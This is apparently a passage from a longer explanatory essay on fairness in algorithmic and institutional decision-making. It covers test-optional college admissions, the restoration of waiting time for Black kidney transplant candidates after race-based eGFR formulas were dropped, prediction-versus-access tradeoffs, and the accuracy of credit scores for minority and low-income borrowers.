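If barriers keep students from taking the test at random and the college has other good evidence about applicants, dropping the requirement improves both the class's grades and its diversity. The requirement does much less harm when students decide for themselves whether to take the test. They already know their grades and take it only if their chance of a place makes it worthwhile, so most of those who skip it would not have got in anyway.

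We can't tell from the simulation which case is closer to the truth. Over 99.9% of the Texas applicants had test scores, so the researchers had to invent the barriers. They also assumed that the students who choose for themselves judge their chances correctly.

Hyman estimates that about a third of able poor students take neither test. The other two thirds take one, a much larger share than the Californian figure for poor students in general would suggest. Able students do seem more likely to take the test, though cost and distance still stop many of them. If two thirds of B could take it, the invented college would serve B better by keeping the requirement. Several states have made a test free and compulsory in public schools. In the example, that would be better for B than either keeping or dropping the requirement with the barriers in place, and it would also give the college its strongest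 class.

Competition between colleges complicates the decision to drop a test. Suppose a student values a place at her favourite college at 3 and a place at her second choice at 2, and the burden of taking the test is equivalent to 2. Only the favourite requires it. If she is sure of a place at the second college, she would gain only 1 by moving up, which is less than the burden of the test, so she doesn't take it. A weaker student whom the second college would reject may take it, because she would gain the full 3. Garg and colleagues show that the more popular college can end up with the weaker class as a result. In their simulation with these values, both colleges drop the test, although the more popular one would have had its best class if both had required it. A college may therefore drop its requirement because of its competitors, regardless of how useful it thinks the test is.

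### Applicants who withhold their scores

Making the test optional seems like a good compromise if everyone with a score sends it. Suppose they do, half of B can take the test, and the invented college judges applicants without scores on their grades. B then gets 36% of the places, more than if the college required the test or dropped it, and the class averages 113.0. But real applicants can withhold a disappointing score, and then the college can't distinguish them from applicants who never took the test. Applicants may also misjudge which scores to withhold.

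Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied this at Dartmouth, the Ivy League college where they work. They compared about 42,000 applicants from two years when Dartmouth required test scores with about 57,000 from two years when it didn't. In the optional years, 46% of applicants, or about 26,000 people, asked the college not to use their scores. About 5,000 of them had already sent a score when they took the test. Admissions officers didn't see those scores, but the researchers later could.

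They counted applicants as less advantaged if they were in the first generation of their family to go to college, attended a high school in the most disadvantaged fifth of American high schools, or lived in a neighbourhood with below-median income. The table below shows this group's chances of admission. The SAT runs from 400 to 1600, and the second row was calculated from the study's regression results.

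| SAT score of less advantaged applicant | Withheld score | Sent score |
|---|---|---|
| 1420 or above | 2.9% | 10.2% |
| Below 1420 | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Many of the high scorers who withheld their scores seem to have made a mistake, which is understandable because a 1400 looked weak next to the median of 1520 among Dartmouth's students. Dartmouth reads scores in context, however, and a 1400 is impressive from a school where three quarters of students score below 1200. When the college required scores, less advantaged applicants with between 1400 and 1440 had an 8.0% chance of admission, compared with 3.8% for other applicants. Yet when scores were optional, about half of the applicants in this range sent them, whatever their background.

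Sending a high score also helped applicants more if their school had sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications over the four years. This fits Garg and colleagues' account, in which a test matters most for students whose other evidence the college can't interpret.

The study wasn't an experiment, and applicants who sent a score may have had better essays or grades than those who withheld the same score, so the size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure of 3.6 times makes it seem. Higher scores among those who sent them don't fully explain the gap, because it is about as large between 1450 and 1490. In that range, 7.4% of less advantaged applicants who sent their scores got in, compared with 2.0% of those who withheld them.

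Sacerdote and colleagues think that some of the lost places went to other disadvantaged students, whose scores were lower and who did slightly better by withholding those scores. If the aim is to help disadvantaged applicants as a group, these students' gains must be counted too. Dartmouth could also have kept the test optional and told applicants which scores were worth sending, although the researchers doubt that even well-informed students could work out how a college reads a score in context.

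A college may have another reason to let applicants withhold scores. *Test-Optional Admissions* (2025) sets out an economic model of a college that suffers when the public dislikes its decisions. People complain when the college admits someone with a low score over someone with a high one, but they have less to complain about if it never receives the low score. Some colleges may care more about avoiding these complaints than about improving access.

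### How much a college loses without scores

At Dartmouth, test scores alone explained 22% of the variation in first-year grades, and high school grades alone explained 9%. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, a larger study of similarly selective colleges by Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, found that a difference in test scores predicted four times as large a difference in college grades as the same difference in high school grades, with each measured relative to its usual spread. It also found that disadvantaged students did no better at college than their scores predicted. B's scores in the invented college are missing ten points, but if this finding holds elsewhere, real tests do not similarly underpredict disadvantaged students' grades.

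The pattern reverses at less selective colleges. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* examined students who started at a large urban system between 2010 and 2019. City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* (2026) reports that students whose high school grades were one standard deviation higher had college grades 0.36 points higher, while the same difference in test scores went with only 0.14 points. One likely reason is that nearly all applicants to elite colleges have excellent school grades, so grades do little to distinguish them.

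Even a test that greatly improves predictions may do little to improve decisions. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,092 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Their model based on undergraduate grades and the standing of the applicant's university explained 18% of the variation in first-semester grades. Adding scores from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, raised this to 35%. They then used each model to pick the best fifth of applicants. First-semester grades would have averaged 3.58 in the class chosen without the GRE and 3.63 in the class chosen with it.

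The improvement is small because about 87% of applicants got the same decision from both models. Those who got different decisions were usually similar people near the threshold. When the researchers used AI to extract another 396 measures from transcripts, essays, letters and CVs, the gain from adding the GRE fell to 0.03 points. The two classes had nearly the same mix of races and undergraduate universities.

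If predictions and grades follow bell curves, the gain depends on the improvement in the correlation between them, multiplied by a factor that rises with selectivity. That factor is 1.4 for a college that admits 20% of its applicants and 2.1 for one that admits 5%, so the gain from the same test is 50% larger at the more selective college.

By this standard, the example of the invented college overstates the value of a test. Its test raises the average skill of the class by 0.3 standard deviations, while Gaebler and colleagues found a gain of about 0.09. A college that reads the whole file carefully would presumably lose less by dropping its test, and so would have reason to drop it at higher levels of access. But careful reading takes money and skill that many colleges lack. The study also observed grades for only the 2,159 people who enrolled and had to estimate everyone else's. It covered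 only years when the programme required the GRE, so it couldn't show who would have applied without that requirement.

Schools are a useful comparison because every pupil can take the test. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) studied teachers who recommend pupils for academic tracks and can raise a recommendation after seeing a test score. Seeing the scores led teachers to do so more often for immigrant and low-income pupils, which suggests that they had underestimated some of these pupils. A significant number of the pupils they moved up failed to complete the harder track, so the scores also led to mistakes.

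### Who applied and who enrolled

Removing a requirement can bring in new applicants. Garg and colleagues cite figures from Berkeley, where applications from under-represented minorities to doctoral programmes rose by 42% after the university dropped its GRE requirement, while all graduate applications rose by 19%. There was no comparison group, and the figures don't show how many applicants were admitted.

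Applicants' response at elite undergraduate colleges was disappointing. Dartmouth received 35% more applications after making scores optional, but the share of applicants who were less advantaged fell from about 25% to 20%, partly because more international students applied. In *Test-Optional College Admissions*, Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025) used data from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021 and found that under-represented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates. Those colleges still enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly low-income and first-generation students. They also found that more high scorers enrolled at less selective colleges, and some of these students might have done well at better ones.

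How a college weighs the rest of an application seems to matter more for diversity than announcing that test scores are optional. *Same Policy, No Standardized Outcome* (Hsu and Sharkey, 2025) examined 16 years of data on American colleges. According to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Optional Test-Score Admissions Requirements Affect Student Diversity* (2025), colleges that went test-optional but still emphasised scores and other numerical measures had no significant increase in under-represented students after three years, while those that gave such measures less weight had an increase of about 2%. Colleges under financial pressure were also less likely to become more diverse, perhaps because they needed students who could pay.

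Older research found similarly small effects. The sociologist Christopher Bennett compared colleges that dropped their test requirements before the pandemic with similar colleges that kept them. According to The Hechinger Report, the share of low-income students rose by three percentage points at the test-optional colleges, but only about one point of that rise remained after comparison with the colleges that kept their requirements.

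None of these studies of optional scores directly tests Garg and colleagues' theorems, which compare requiring a score with ignoring it. Most of the colleges still used the scores they received. Many also changed policy during a pandemic that disrupted schools, finances and travel. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that going test-optional reliably makes a large difference to the makeup of a class, but it doesn't show how many able students a strict requirement would exclude.

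### Why a simpler application can hurt

Dropping a feature can also give a college a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, imagine a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged students with excellent essays lose a way to show their ability. And if fewer disadvantaged students write excellent essays, perhaps because their schools taught writing badly, the college can use group membership to guess essay quality.

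Suppose 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, have the same grades, and the college has 75 places. It values an applicant with a strong essay at 90 and one with a weak essay at 70. Half of A's applicants and a quarter of B's have strong essays.

| How the college chooses | B's share of places | Average value of class |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and group, and draws lots | 50% | 77.5 |
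| Ignores essays but uses group averages | 0% | 80 |
| Reads everyone's essays | 33% | 90 |
| Reads only B's essays, takes the strong ones, then draws lots | 62% | 80.5 |

A college that reads every essay gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it stops reading essays, a college that knows applicants' groups and wants the strongest class will fill every place from group A, because the average A applicant is worth 80 and the average B applicant 75. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive to favor the advantaged group arises whenever a model lumps together applicants of different value, provided that group membership itself does not affect an applicant's value and the disadvantaged group has fewer members with high-value records.

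"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that the racial gap in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. Employers who couldn't see whether an applicant had a criminal record may have used race to guess who had one.

Their other main result is that for every simplified rule, some more complicated rule is both more accurate and more equitable. The proof works by separating out disadvantaged applicants who are better than the average of the people they are lumped with, or advantaged applicants who are worse. Reading only B's essays does this, and it is both more accurate and more equitable than the lottery.

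This argument for keeping features is weaker than it may seem. Reading everyone's essays gives B fewer places than the lottery, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model with the most features is the fairest. The rule that beats the lottery treats applicants differently by group, which American colleges may not do by race. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that every applicant has a value for every feature. Anyone can submit an essay, even a bad one, but a student who can't get to a test centre has no score.

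### Adding information about schools and neighbourhoods

A college can keep a feature that disadvantages some applicants and add others that help it interpret the evidence. The College Board, which runs the SAT, intended its Landscape tool to do this. According to the College Board's *Recruitment and Admissions*, Landscape gave colleges general information about an applicant's high school and neighbourhood, and let them compare her SAT score with the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles at her school. It contained no data on individual students' circumstances and didn't use race.

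An earlier version of the tool summed up a student's surroundings in a single number, which became known as an "adversity score". Georgetown University reports that 50 colleges tried it. Some said it helped them diversify their enrolment, while others doubted that it had any effect or worried that it oversimplified students' lives. In 2019 the College Board withdrew the score and renamed the tool Landscape, but continued to supply the underlying information.

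Context of this kind can serve two purposes, and a college should be clear about which it intends. It can improve the estimate of what a student knows, for example by showing that an unfamiliar school marks harshly. It can also identify students who deserve extra credit for what they have overcome. Friedman and colleagues found that disadvantaged students do no better than their scores predict, which suggests that elite colleges that favour a 1400 from a poor school are mostly giving credit for obstacles overcome. Sacerdote and colleagues say the same of Dartmouth, which they think is impressed by a high score achieved despite obstacles, apart from the grades it predicts.

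Reading scores in context can have a large effect on admissions. Dartmouth's admission rates were roughly the same at every income level, even though applicants from richer neighbourhoods had higher scores. If the college had judged everyone by the standard it applied to the richest tenth of neighbourhoods, admission rates would have risen steeply with income. Dartmouth used Landscape's measures to put scores in context, but the study doesn't separate the tool's effect from the admissions officers' judgement.

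Experiments led by Michael Bastedo at the University of Michigan come closer to isolating the effect of information about applicants' high schools and home towns. According to the university's summary, this information made admission outcomes more equitable for students of lower socioeconomic status. The experiments are better evidence than the College Board's own *Landscape FAQ*, which reports that over 90% of colleges in the pilot found it easier to take context into account. That shows the colleges liked the tool, but not that it changed whom they admitted.

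The College Board discontinued Landscape in September 2025. It cited changes in federal and state policy on how colleges use demographic and geographic information, according to Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure*. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education links the decision to pressure from the Trump administration and legal scrutiny from Students for Fair Admissions, the group that won the 2023 Supreme Court case against racial preferences.

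A neighbourhood's income may be correlated with race even when nobody records race, which creates a legal difficulty. Supporters of Landscape consider it race-neutral, and the University of Maryland's *RIP Landscape* reports Professor Julie Park's argument that ending it undermines efforts to admit more low-income students. Opponents suspect that colleges use such information to replace the racial preferences they can no longer apply. Test-optional admissions have come under similar suspicion. Drozdowski (2025), in *Is Test-Optional College Admissions a DEI Policy?*, describes a February 2025 letter in which the federal Education Department warned colleges to end diversity programmes, including test-optional admissions. A college that wants to widen access therefore has to consider its motives as well as its methods, since officials may object to a policy that never mentions race if they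 think its purpose is to change the racial mix.

The loss of Landscape also weakens the case for requiring tests. In simulations by Garg and colleagues, a college that ignored applicants' groups when estimating their skill treated equally skilled students from different groups less equally, at every skill level, than a college that took group into account. For the most skilled students, dropping the test narrowed the gap between groups at the college that ignored group but widened it at the college that considered it. Dartmouth's argument for requiring scores also depends on someone recognising a 1400 from a struggling rural school as exceptional.

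Colleges can rebuild part of the tool themselves. The data on neighbourhood income, housing stability and adults' education come from a public census survey. The College Board supplied each school's college-going rate and the spread of its students' SAT scores, which are harder to replace for a school that sends a college one applicant every few years.

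## What restoring lost waiting time did for Black kidney patients

For about two decades, the usual formulas for estimating kidney function made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, so many Black patients started waiting for a transplant later than they should have. The American transplant system barred those formulas in 2022 to help future patients, and in 2023 it began restoring lost waiting time to patients who had already been delayed.

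### The race multiplier

Kidneys remove a waste product called creatinine from the blood. The speed at which they do so, the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), is hard to measure directly, so laboratories use equations to estimate it from the creatinine in a blood sample and details such as the patient's age and sex. The researchers who developed these equations found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured kidney function, according to WHYY's *How a clinical tool meant to predict kidney function could be hurting Black patients*. They attributed this to greater muscle mass and multiplied every Black patient's estimate by a fixed number. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equation published in 1999 came to raise the estimate by 21%, and later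 ones by 16% or 8%.

A patient can start building up waiting time once her estimated GFR is 20 or lower or she is on dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. Suppose a Black patient's estimate is 18 before the formula adjusts for race. A 16% increase raises it to 20.9, so she misses the cut-off, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test qualifies. She has to wait until her unadjusted estimate falls to 17.2. If it falls by two points a year, she qualifies almost a year and a half after it reached 20. With the 21% increase, the delay is about a year and nine months.

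The multiplier was itself meant to correct a mean bias. If Black patients have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, an equation without race underestimates their kidney function, much as the invented college's test underestimates B students' skill. But the evidence for this difference came from studies with few Black participants, and Obayemi and colleagues call the muscle theory a misconception. Kidney specialists argued for years about whether the equations were more accurate with or without race. In 2021, a task force from two national kidney organisations recommended dropping it. Including race in the kidney equations lowered Black patients' apparent need, whereas in the colorectal cancer study it had raised their priority.

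### Two corrections

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, barred race-based equations from 27 July 2022. Little changed at first. OPTN reported that centres added 6,605 Black patients to the waiting list in the six months before the ban and 6,629 in the six months after, and the number of transplants hardly changed either. One likely reason is that the ban didn't alter anyone's existing start date, so a patient who should have started waiting in 2019 but had started in 2021 was still missing two years of waiting time.

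A second policy dealt with those patients. According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, the network's board approved it on 5 December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023. (Mass General Brigham's press release *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* dates the announcement to December 2023, when centres had almost finished the work.) The original proposal only encouraged centres to take part, but the final policy required them to. Centres had a year to notify everyone on their lists and search Black patients' records for a blood test that gave a GFR above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without it. The date of that test became the patient's new start date for waiting time. Good Morning America reported that one woman's start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

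Restoring waiting time is a counterfactual correction, but it doesn't require imagining a patient as a member of another race, because the formula used race in a single multiplication that anyone can undo. Laboratories had often printed both results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, so an old report could show the multiplier's exact effect. Centres still needed the old results and had to know which patients were Black. Obayemi and colleagues cite reports that some clinics erased results calculated with race, which may have destroyed evidence their patients needed.

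The policy was generous in counting time from before a patient joined the list. Li (2024) explains in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* that a patient whose GFR reaches 20 before she joins normally starts waiting only on the day she joins. Restored time runs from the old blood test, even if that was years earlier. Howell (2024) shows in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* that more than half of the registrations that gained time in the first year dated from 2022 or 2023, so much of the restored time must come from before those patients joined. The policy assumes that they would have joined as soon as they qualified. This is reasonable for many of them because the multiplier did delay referrals, but the policy can put a Black patient ahead of a white patient whose kidneys declined just as early and who joined on the same day.

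### The effect on transplants

The main national study, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 people on the waiting list, 56,344 of them Black, and transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 people gained waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years.

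The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before a policy and another to the months after it, then measures the jump between them. Among Black candidates, the transplant rate jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, a pace that would cancel more than half of the jump over thirty months.

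A kidney specialist interviewed in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* says the gains flattened out because the policy had already made up for the waiting time Black candidates had lost. That may be part of the reason, but the rate for all other candidates fell at the same pace, even though they had no lost time to restore. Something that affected everyone probably contributed too. If so, Black candidates kept most of what they had gained relative to others.

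The design can't separate the effect of the credits from the effects of other changes that happened at about the same time. It estimated the earlier trend from only a year of data, and the ban on race-based equations took effect halfway through that year. The credits also arrived gradually. By Howell's count, centres' requests led to about 600 changes of start date in the first three months of 2023 and 2,320 in June alone. Any effect should therefore have built up over the spring and summer, which a model with a sudden jump followed by a straight line describes poorly.

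A separate analysis makes it more likely that the policy caused the rise. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, followed 166,099 adults month by month, for fourteen months before the policy change and fourteen months after. They adjusted for differences in diagnosis, insurance, time on dialysis and several other characteristics. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling for both groups, with no apparent difference between them, so there is no sign yet that the policy saved lives, and most of the people who had gained waiting time were still waiting for a transplant.

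Simple before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. Li found that Black candidates' chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney within a year of joining the list rose from 23.7% to 26.9% after the 2022 ban. But Asian candidates' chance rose by about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, even though they had no waiting time restored.

### Whether other patients lost kidneys

The *JAMA Internal Medicine* study found no significant change in the transplant rate for candidates who weren't Black, even though restoring time to some people must move others down the queue. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that doctors who wrote an accompanying editorial said this debunked "faulty zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi was more cautious and said the supply of kidneys may have grown.

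Supply did grow, as Li's figures show:

| | Two years before the 2022 ban | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants to Black patients | 13,993 | 16,488 |
| Transplants to everyone else | 35,303 | 38,133 |
| Black patients' share | 28.4% | 30.2% |

Patients who weren't Black received 2,830 more kidneys than before. If their share had stayed the same, they would have received about 980 more than that. The 980 is only a rough estimate of what the policy redistributed, because it also reflects the ban and a small rise in Black patients' share of new registrations. Still, Khazanchi's caution seems right. Because supply grew, other patients as a group did no worse than before, but some probably waited longer than they would have without the policy.

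HCPLive's report of the study gives the change for other candidates as 0.6 per 1,000, with a confidence interval of −1.8 to 0.7. The middle of that interval is about −0.6, so the 0.6 is probably missing a minus sign. If so, the best estimate is a small loss, although the data are also consistent with no loss.

The patients who moved down the queue have a weaker complaint than the A students who lost places when the hypothetical college set separate thresholds. Most of these patients had been ahead only because a formula had delayed someone else. The exceptions are those who fell behind a Black patient because her restored waiting time began before she joined the list.

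### People without the old blood tests

Obayemi and colleagues studied how the policy worked at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. UNOS, the organisation that ran the waiting list, had identified 274 Black patients there as candidates for restored waiting time.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying blood test in the centre's records | 104 |
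| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 298 years of waiting time in total, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. The paper's abstract gives these figures correctly, but the main text swaps them. Its conclusion that the median gain exceeded the 1.9 years predicted by earlier modelling is therefore wrong. The correct median matches the national figure. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney.

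The missing records are the more important finding. Patients with kidney disease have blood tests in emergency departments, family doctors' offices and commercial laboratories, and a transplant centre often can't see the results. Without those results, nobody can tell which of the 104 lost waiting time to the multiplier. Some may not have, because UNOS's list didn't establish that each of them had once had a GFR in the affected range.

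Other patients had never had an early test. Some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, which doctors call "crashing onto dialysis". Khazanchi suggests this is one reason fewer than a third of Black candidates gained waiting time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Another possible reason is that some centres had more staff to search old records.

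The share of patients who gained time varied widely between centres. It was 40% at Northwestern, and Obayemi and colleagues cite 26% and 54% at two others. Oza puts the national share at 27%. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher, found that 32% of Black patients' listings gained time in roughly the first year (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*). Schold notes that a centre with a high share may have searched harder or had more patients who qualified. By January 2024, all 230 active kidney programmes had certified that they had reviewed their lists and submitted every required change, so certification is little guide to how thoroughly each one searched.

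Restoring time to some Black patients can also set others back. Suppose two women started waiting in January 2021, and the multiplier had delayed each of them by two years. One has a blood test from 2019 and gets her two years back. The other had the same test at a clinic that has since closed, so she can't get the record and is now two years behind the first. Khazanchi worries that the policy "inherently prioritizes people who had consistent access to care" and may have made some inequities a little worse.

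Schold also suspects that patients with better access to care could find their old results more easily. In the Northwestern data, patients who gained time and those who didn't had similar insurance, education and neighbourhoods. But a study of 274 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and everyone in it had already got onto the waiting list.

Since September 2025, OPTN has also required centres to record which sources they search for old tests and to tell each patient whether they found one. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains that the committee behind the change considered a standard list of sources but decided that centres' records and resources differed too much for one. Several committees of transplant professionals objected to the work of notifying patients who had joined since January 2024. The committee kept that requirement but gave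 centres a year to meet it.

Some patients may want more than restored waiting time. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to continue a civil rights lawsuit against UNOS over inflated kidney scores.

Black patients got more kidneys under the policy, which is good evidence against the view that correcting a decision system changes only its statistics. The policy's limits support the objection that a correction leaves barriers to access in place, but they also show that some barriers are easier to remove than others. Obayemi and colleagues suggest employing staff to help patients find old test results. This could help someone whose results are in another hospital's files, but a patient who wasn't tested for kidney disease until she needed dialysis would have needed to see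 a doctor years earlier.

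## Choosing between a better model and wider access

A transplant centre that can afford one more employee could have her search other hospitals' files for old blood tests, or run a clinic that finds kidney disease earlier. People who object that corrections leave the barriers in place are in effect assuming that the clinic would do more good. Whether they are right depends on how much good an extra dollar would do in each use, which researchers have begun to measure.

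The invented college faces a similar choice. Suppose it requires its test, which only half of group B can take. The college could improve its model by giving B's applicants a further assessment, accurate enough to make the college's evidence about both groups equally precise. Or it could pay for enough tests that two thirds of B can take one.

| What the college does | B's share of places | Average skill of class | Average chance of a place for B students with a skill of 130 |
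|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 112.9 | 48% |
| Adds an assessment for B's applicants | 33% | 113.2 | 49% |
| Pays for more tests | 36% | 113.2 | 63% |

Both options improve the class by the same amount, but the assessment barely helps B's most skilled students. Those who could take the test already got in 95% of the time, and the others never applied. The college would still have to find out what each option costs.

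### The prediction-access ratio

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares spending on a better model with spending on wider access, for programmes that give a scarce good to the people who would benefit most. The paper uses "access" to mean how many people a programme can serve. Everyone in the paper's model has a record and a score, so it leaves out people like the B students who can't take the test.

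The prediction-access ratio is the gain from serving slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. If the ratio is 5, the programme should expand unless expanding costs more than five times as much as improving the model.

When benefits follow a bell curve, the total benefit per member of the population is

αμ + γσφ(z).

The programme can serve a share α of the population. Benefits average μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit is γ, so the model explains a share γ² of the variation in benefit. The cut-off for a place is z standard deviations above the average prediction, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. A lottery would achieve αμ, and the rest of the formula is the gain from prediction.

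If the programme serves fewer than 5% of people, and α and γ rise by equal small steps, Perdomo proves that the ratio is at most

(1/α) × (μ/(σz) + γ)

and at least a quarter of that. When the average benefit is small compared with its spread, the expression is roughly γ/α.

Suppose a tutoring scheme has places for 20 pupils in every 1,000. Tutoring raises test scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's predictions correlate at 0.2 with the actual benefit.

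| Scheme | Total benefit per 1,000 pupils |
|---|---|
| 20 places, correlation 0.20 | 137 points |
| 20 places, correlation 0.21 | 142 points |
| 30 places, correlation 0.20 | 196 points |

Raising α by 0.01 adds 59 points, while raising γ by 0.01 adds about 5, so the ratio is about 12.

Much of the apparently overwhelming advantage of more places comes from the units of comparison. Ten extra places enlarge the scheme by 50%, whereas the better model's correlation is only 5% higher. With a 10% increase in each, two extra places would add 12 points and the better model would add 10. The ratio is therefore not enough to choose between them without the cost of each.

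If a place costs $2,000, ten more places per 1,000 pupils cost $20,000. The small improvement in the model is the better buy if it costs less than about $1,600 per 1,000 pupils. That is very little for one school, but Wisconsin's early warning system covers more than 300,000 pupils. At that scale the limit would be about $490,000, which would pay for a lot of statistical work. Perdomo replies that systems of this size already have data on plenty of pupils, and improve mainly by collecting more facts about each one. The cost of collecting those facts grows with the number of pupils.

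The result also assumes that most people would benefit from getting help, that planners know the costs, and that the model correctly describes how benefits arise. It doesn't cover invasive medical tests, where a good prediction is valuable partly because it spares people who would be harmed. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a pupil graduates, the case for expanding access is even stronger. When far fewer people get help than would benefit from it, Perdomo finds that expanding access is usually the better choice regardless of the model's quality, unless it costs vastly more than improving the model.

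### Finding the worst-off

Perdomo's formula gives equal weight to a point gained by a rich pupil and a point gained by a poor one. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025), the planner instead aims to find as many of the people in most need as possible. An employment office, for instance, might want to interview the 15% of jobseekers who will be out of work longest. It can reach more of them by interviewing more people or by predicting more accurately.

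The table gives results from the bell-curve version of their model. R² is the share of the variation in unemployment that the predictions explain.

| Share of jobseekers interviewed | R² | Share of the worst-off 15% found |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 (random choice) | 15% |
| 15% | 0.15 | 32% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 38% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 47% |

An office that already has a model with an R² of 0.15 gains 15 percentage points by adding interviews and 6 by improving the model. Each change is an increase of two thirds, so the two are the same relative size. An office without a model gains more from adopting one than from adding interviews. A model with an R² of 0.15 raises the share it finds from 15% to 32%, while interviewing a random 25% would find only 25%.

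The same pattern holds more generally. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort", meaning that small improvements do the most good when the model explains almost nothing or almost everything. In the second case, the office must also have about as many interviews as there are people in need. Between these extremes, they prove that extra capacity is at least as valuable as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the group in need makes up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the office can't interview more people than the group contains. Most real programmes fall within this range.

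This was checked on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. A model trained on spells from 2010 and 2011 explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed when tested on spells from 2015. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An office using the model to choose whom to interview would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed by interviewing 10% of jobseekers, and 56% by interviewing 25%.

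The researchers simulated a slightly better model by shrinking all of the original model's errors by the same proportion. Extra interviews were still more valuable than the better model over a wide range of capacities. The researchers also tried a decision tree only four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. It found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people in most need than the complex model did, and an office could make up the difference by interviewing some more people.

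However, to reach three quarters of the people in need, the office would have to interview about 40% of all jobseekers, and only about 11 of every 40 people interviewed would go on to be unemployed for more than a year. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat the other 29 interviews as harmless. That is reasonable for a short conversation, but not if each interview leads to an expensive training course.

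A model with a good average R² can also explain almost none of the variation within one group. For that group, the office might do more good by gathering better evidence than by holding extra interviews. American credit scores are the best-studied example of a model that is less accurate for disadvantaged people.

### What noisy credit scores cost

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the anonymised credit reports of 50 million Americans to property records, information about lenders, and a marketing database. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and classed mortgage applicants in the bottom quarter by estimated income as low-income.

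Checking the accuracy of a credit score is difficult because a rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on. Blattner and Nelson used applicants' credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans, and recorded whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind within two years. The credit score's ranking accuracy was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others, on the same measure as in the colorectal cancer study, where 0.5 is a pure guess. The gap between low-income and higher-income applicants was larger, at 0.787 against 0.868.

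Blattner and Nelson tested whether the accuracy gap arises because lenders fit their models mostly to white, richer borrowers. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Fitting a separate model for each group made no real difference to the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal influence on a shared model, so a better algorithm wouldn't fix it.

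The contents of the files matter much more. The accuracy figure is 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants are about twice as likely to have only one or two. They are also more likely to have defaulted before, which makes their later behaviour harder to predict, and less likely to have had a mortgage. When Blattner and Nelson compared people with similar files, about half of the accuracy gap disappeared.

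The other half is mostly among people who have never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports omit, didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make their first default harder for anyone to predict. Thin files are only part of the half that the researchers could explain, although people often summarise the study as showing that thin files cause the problem.

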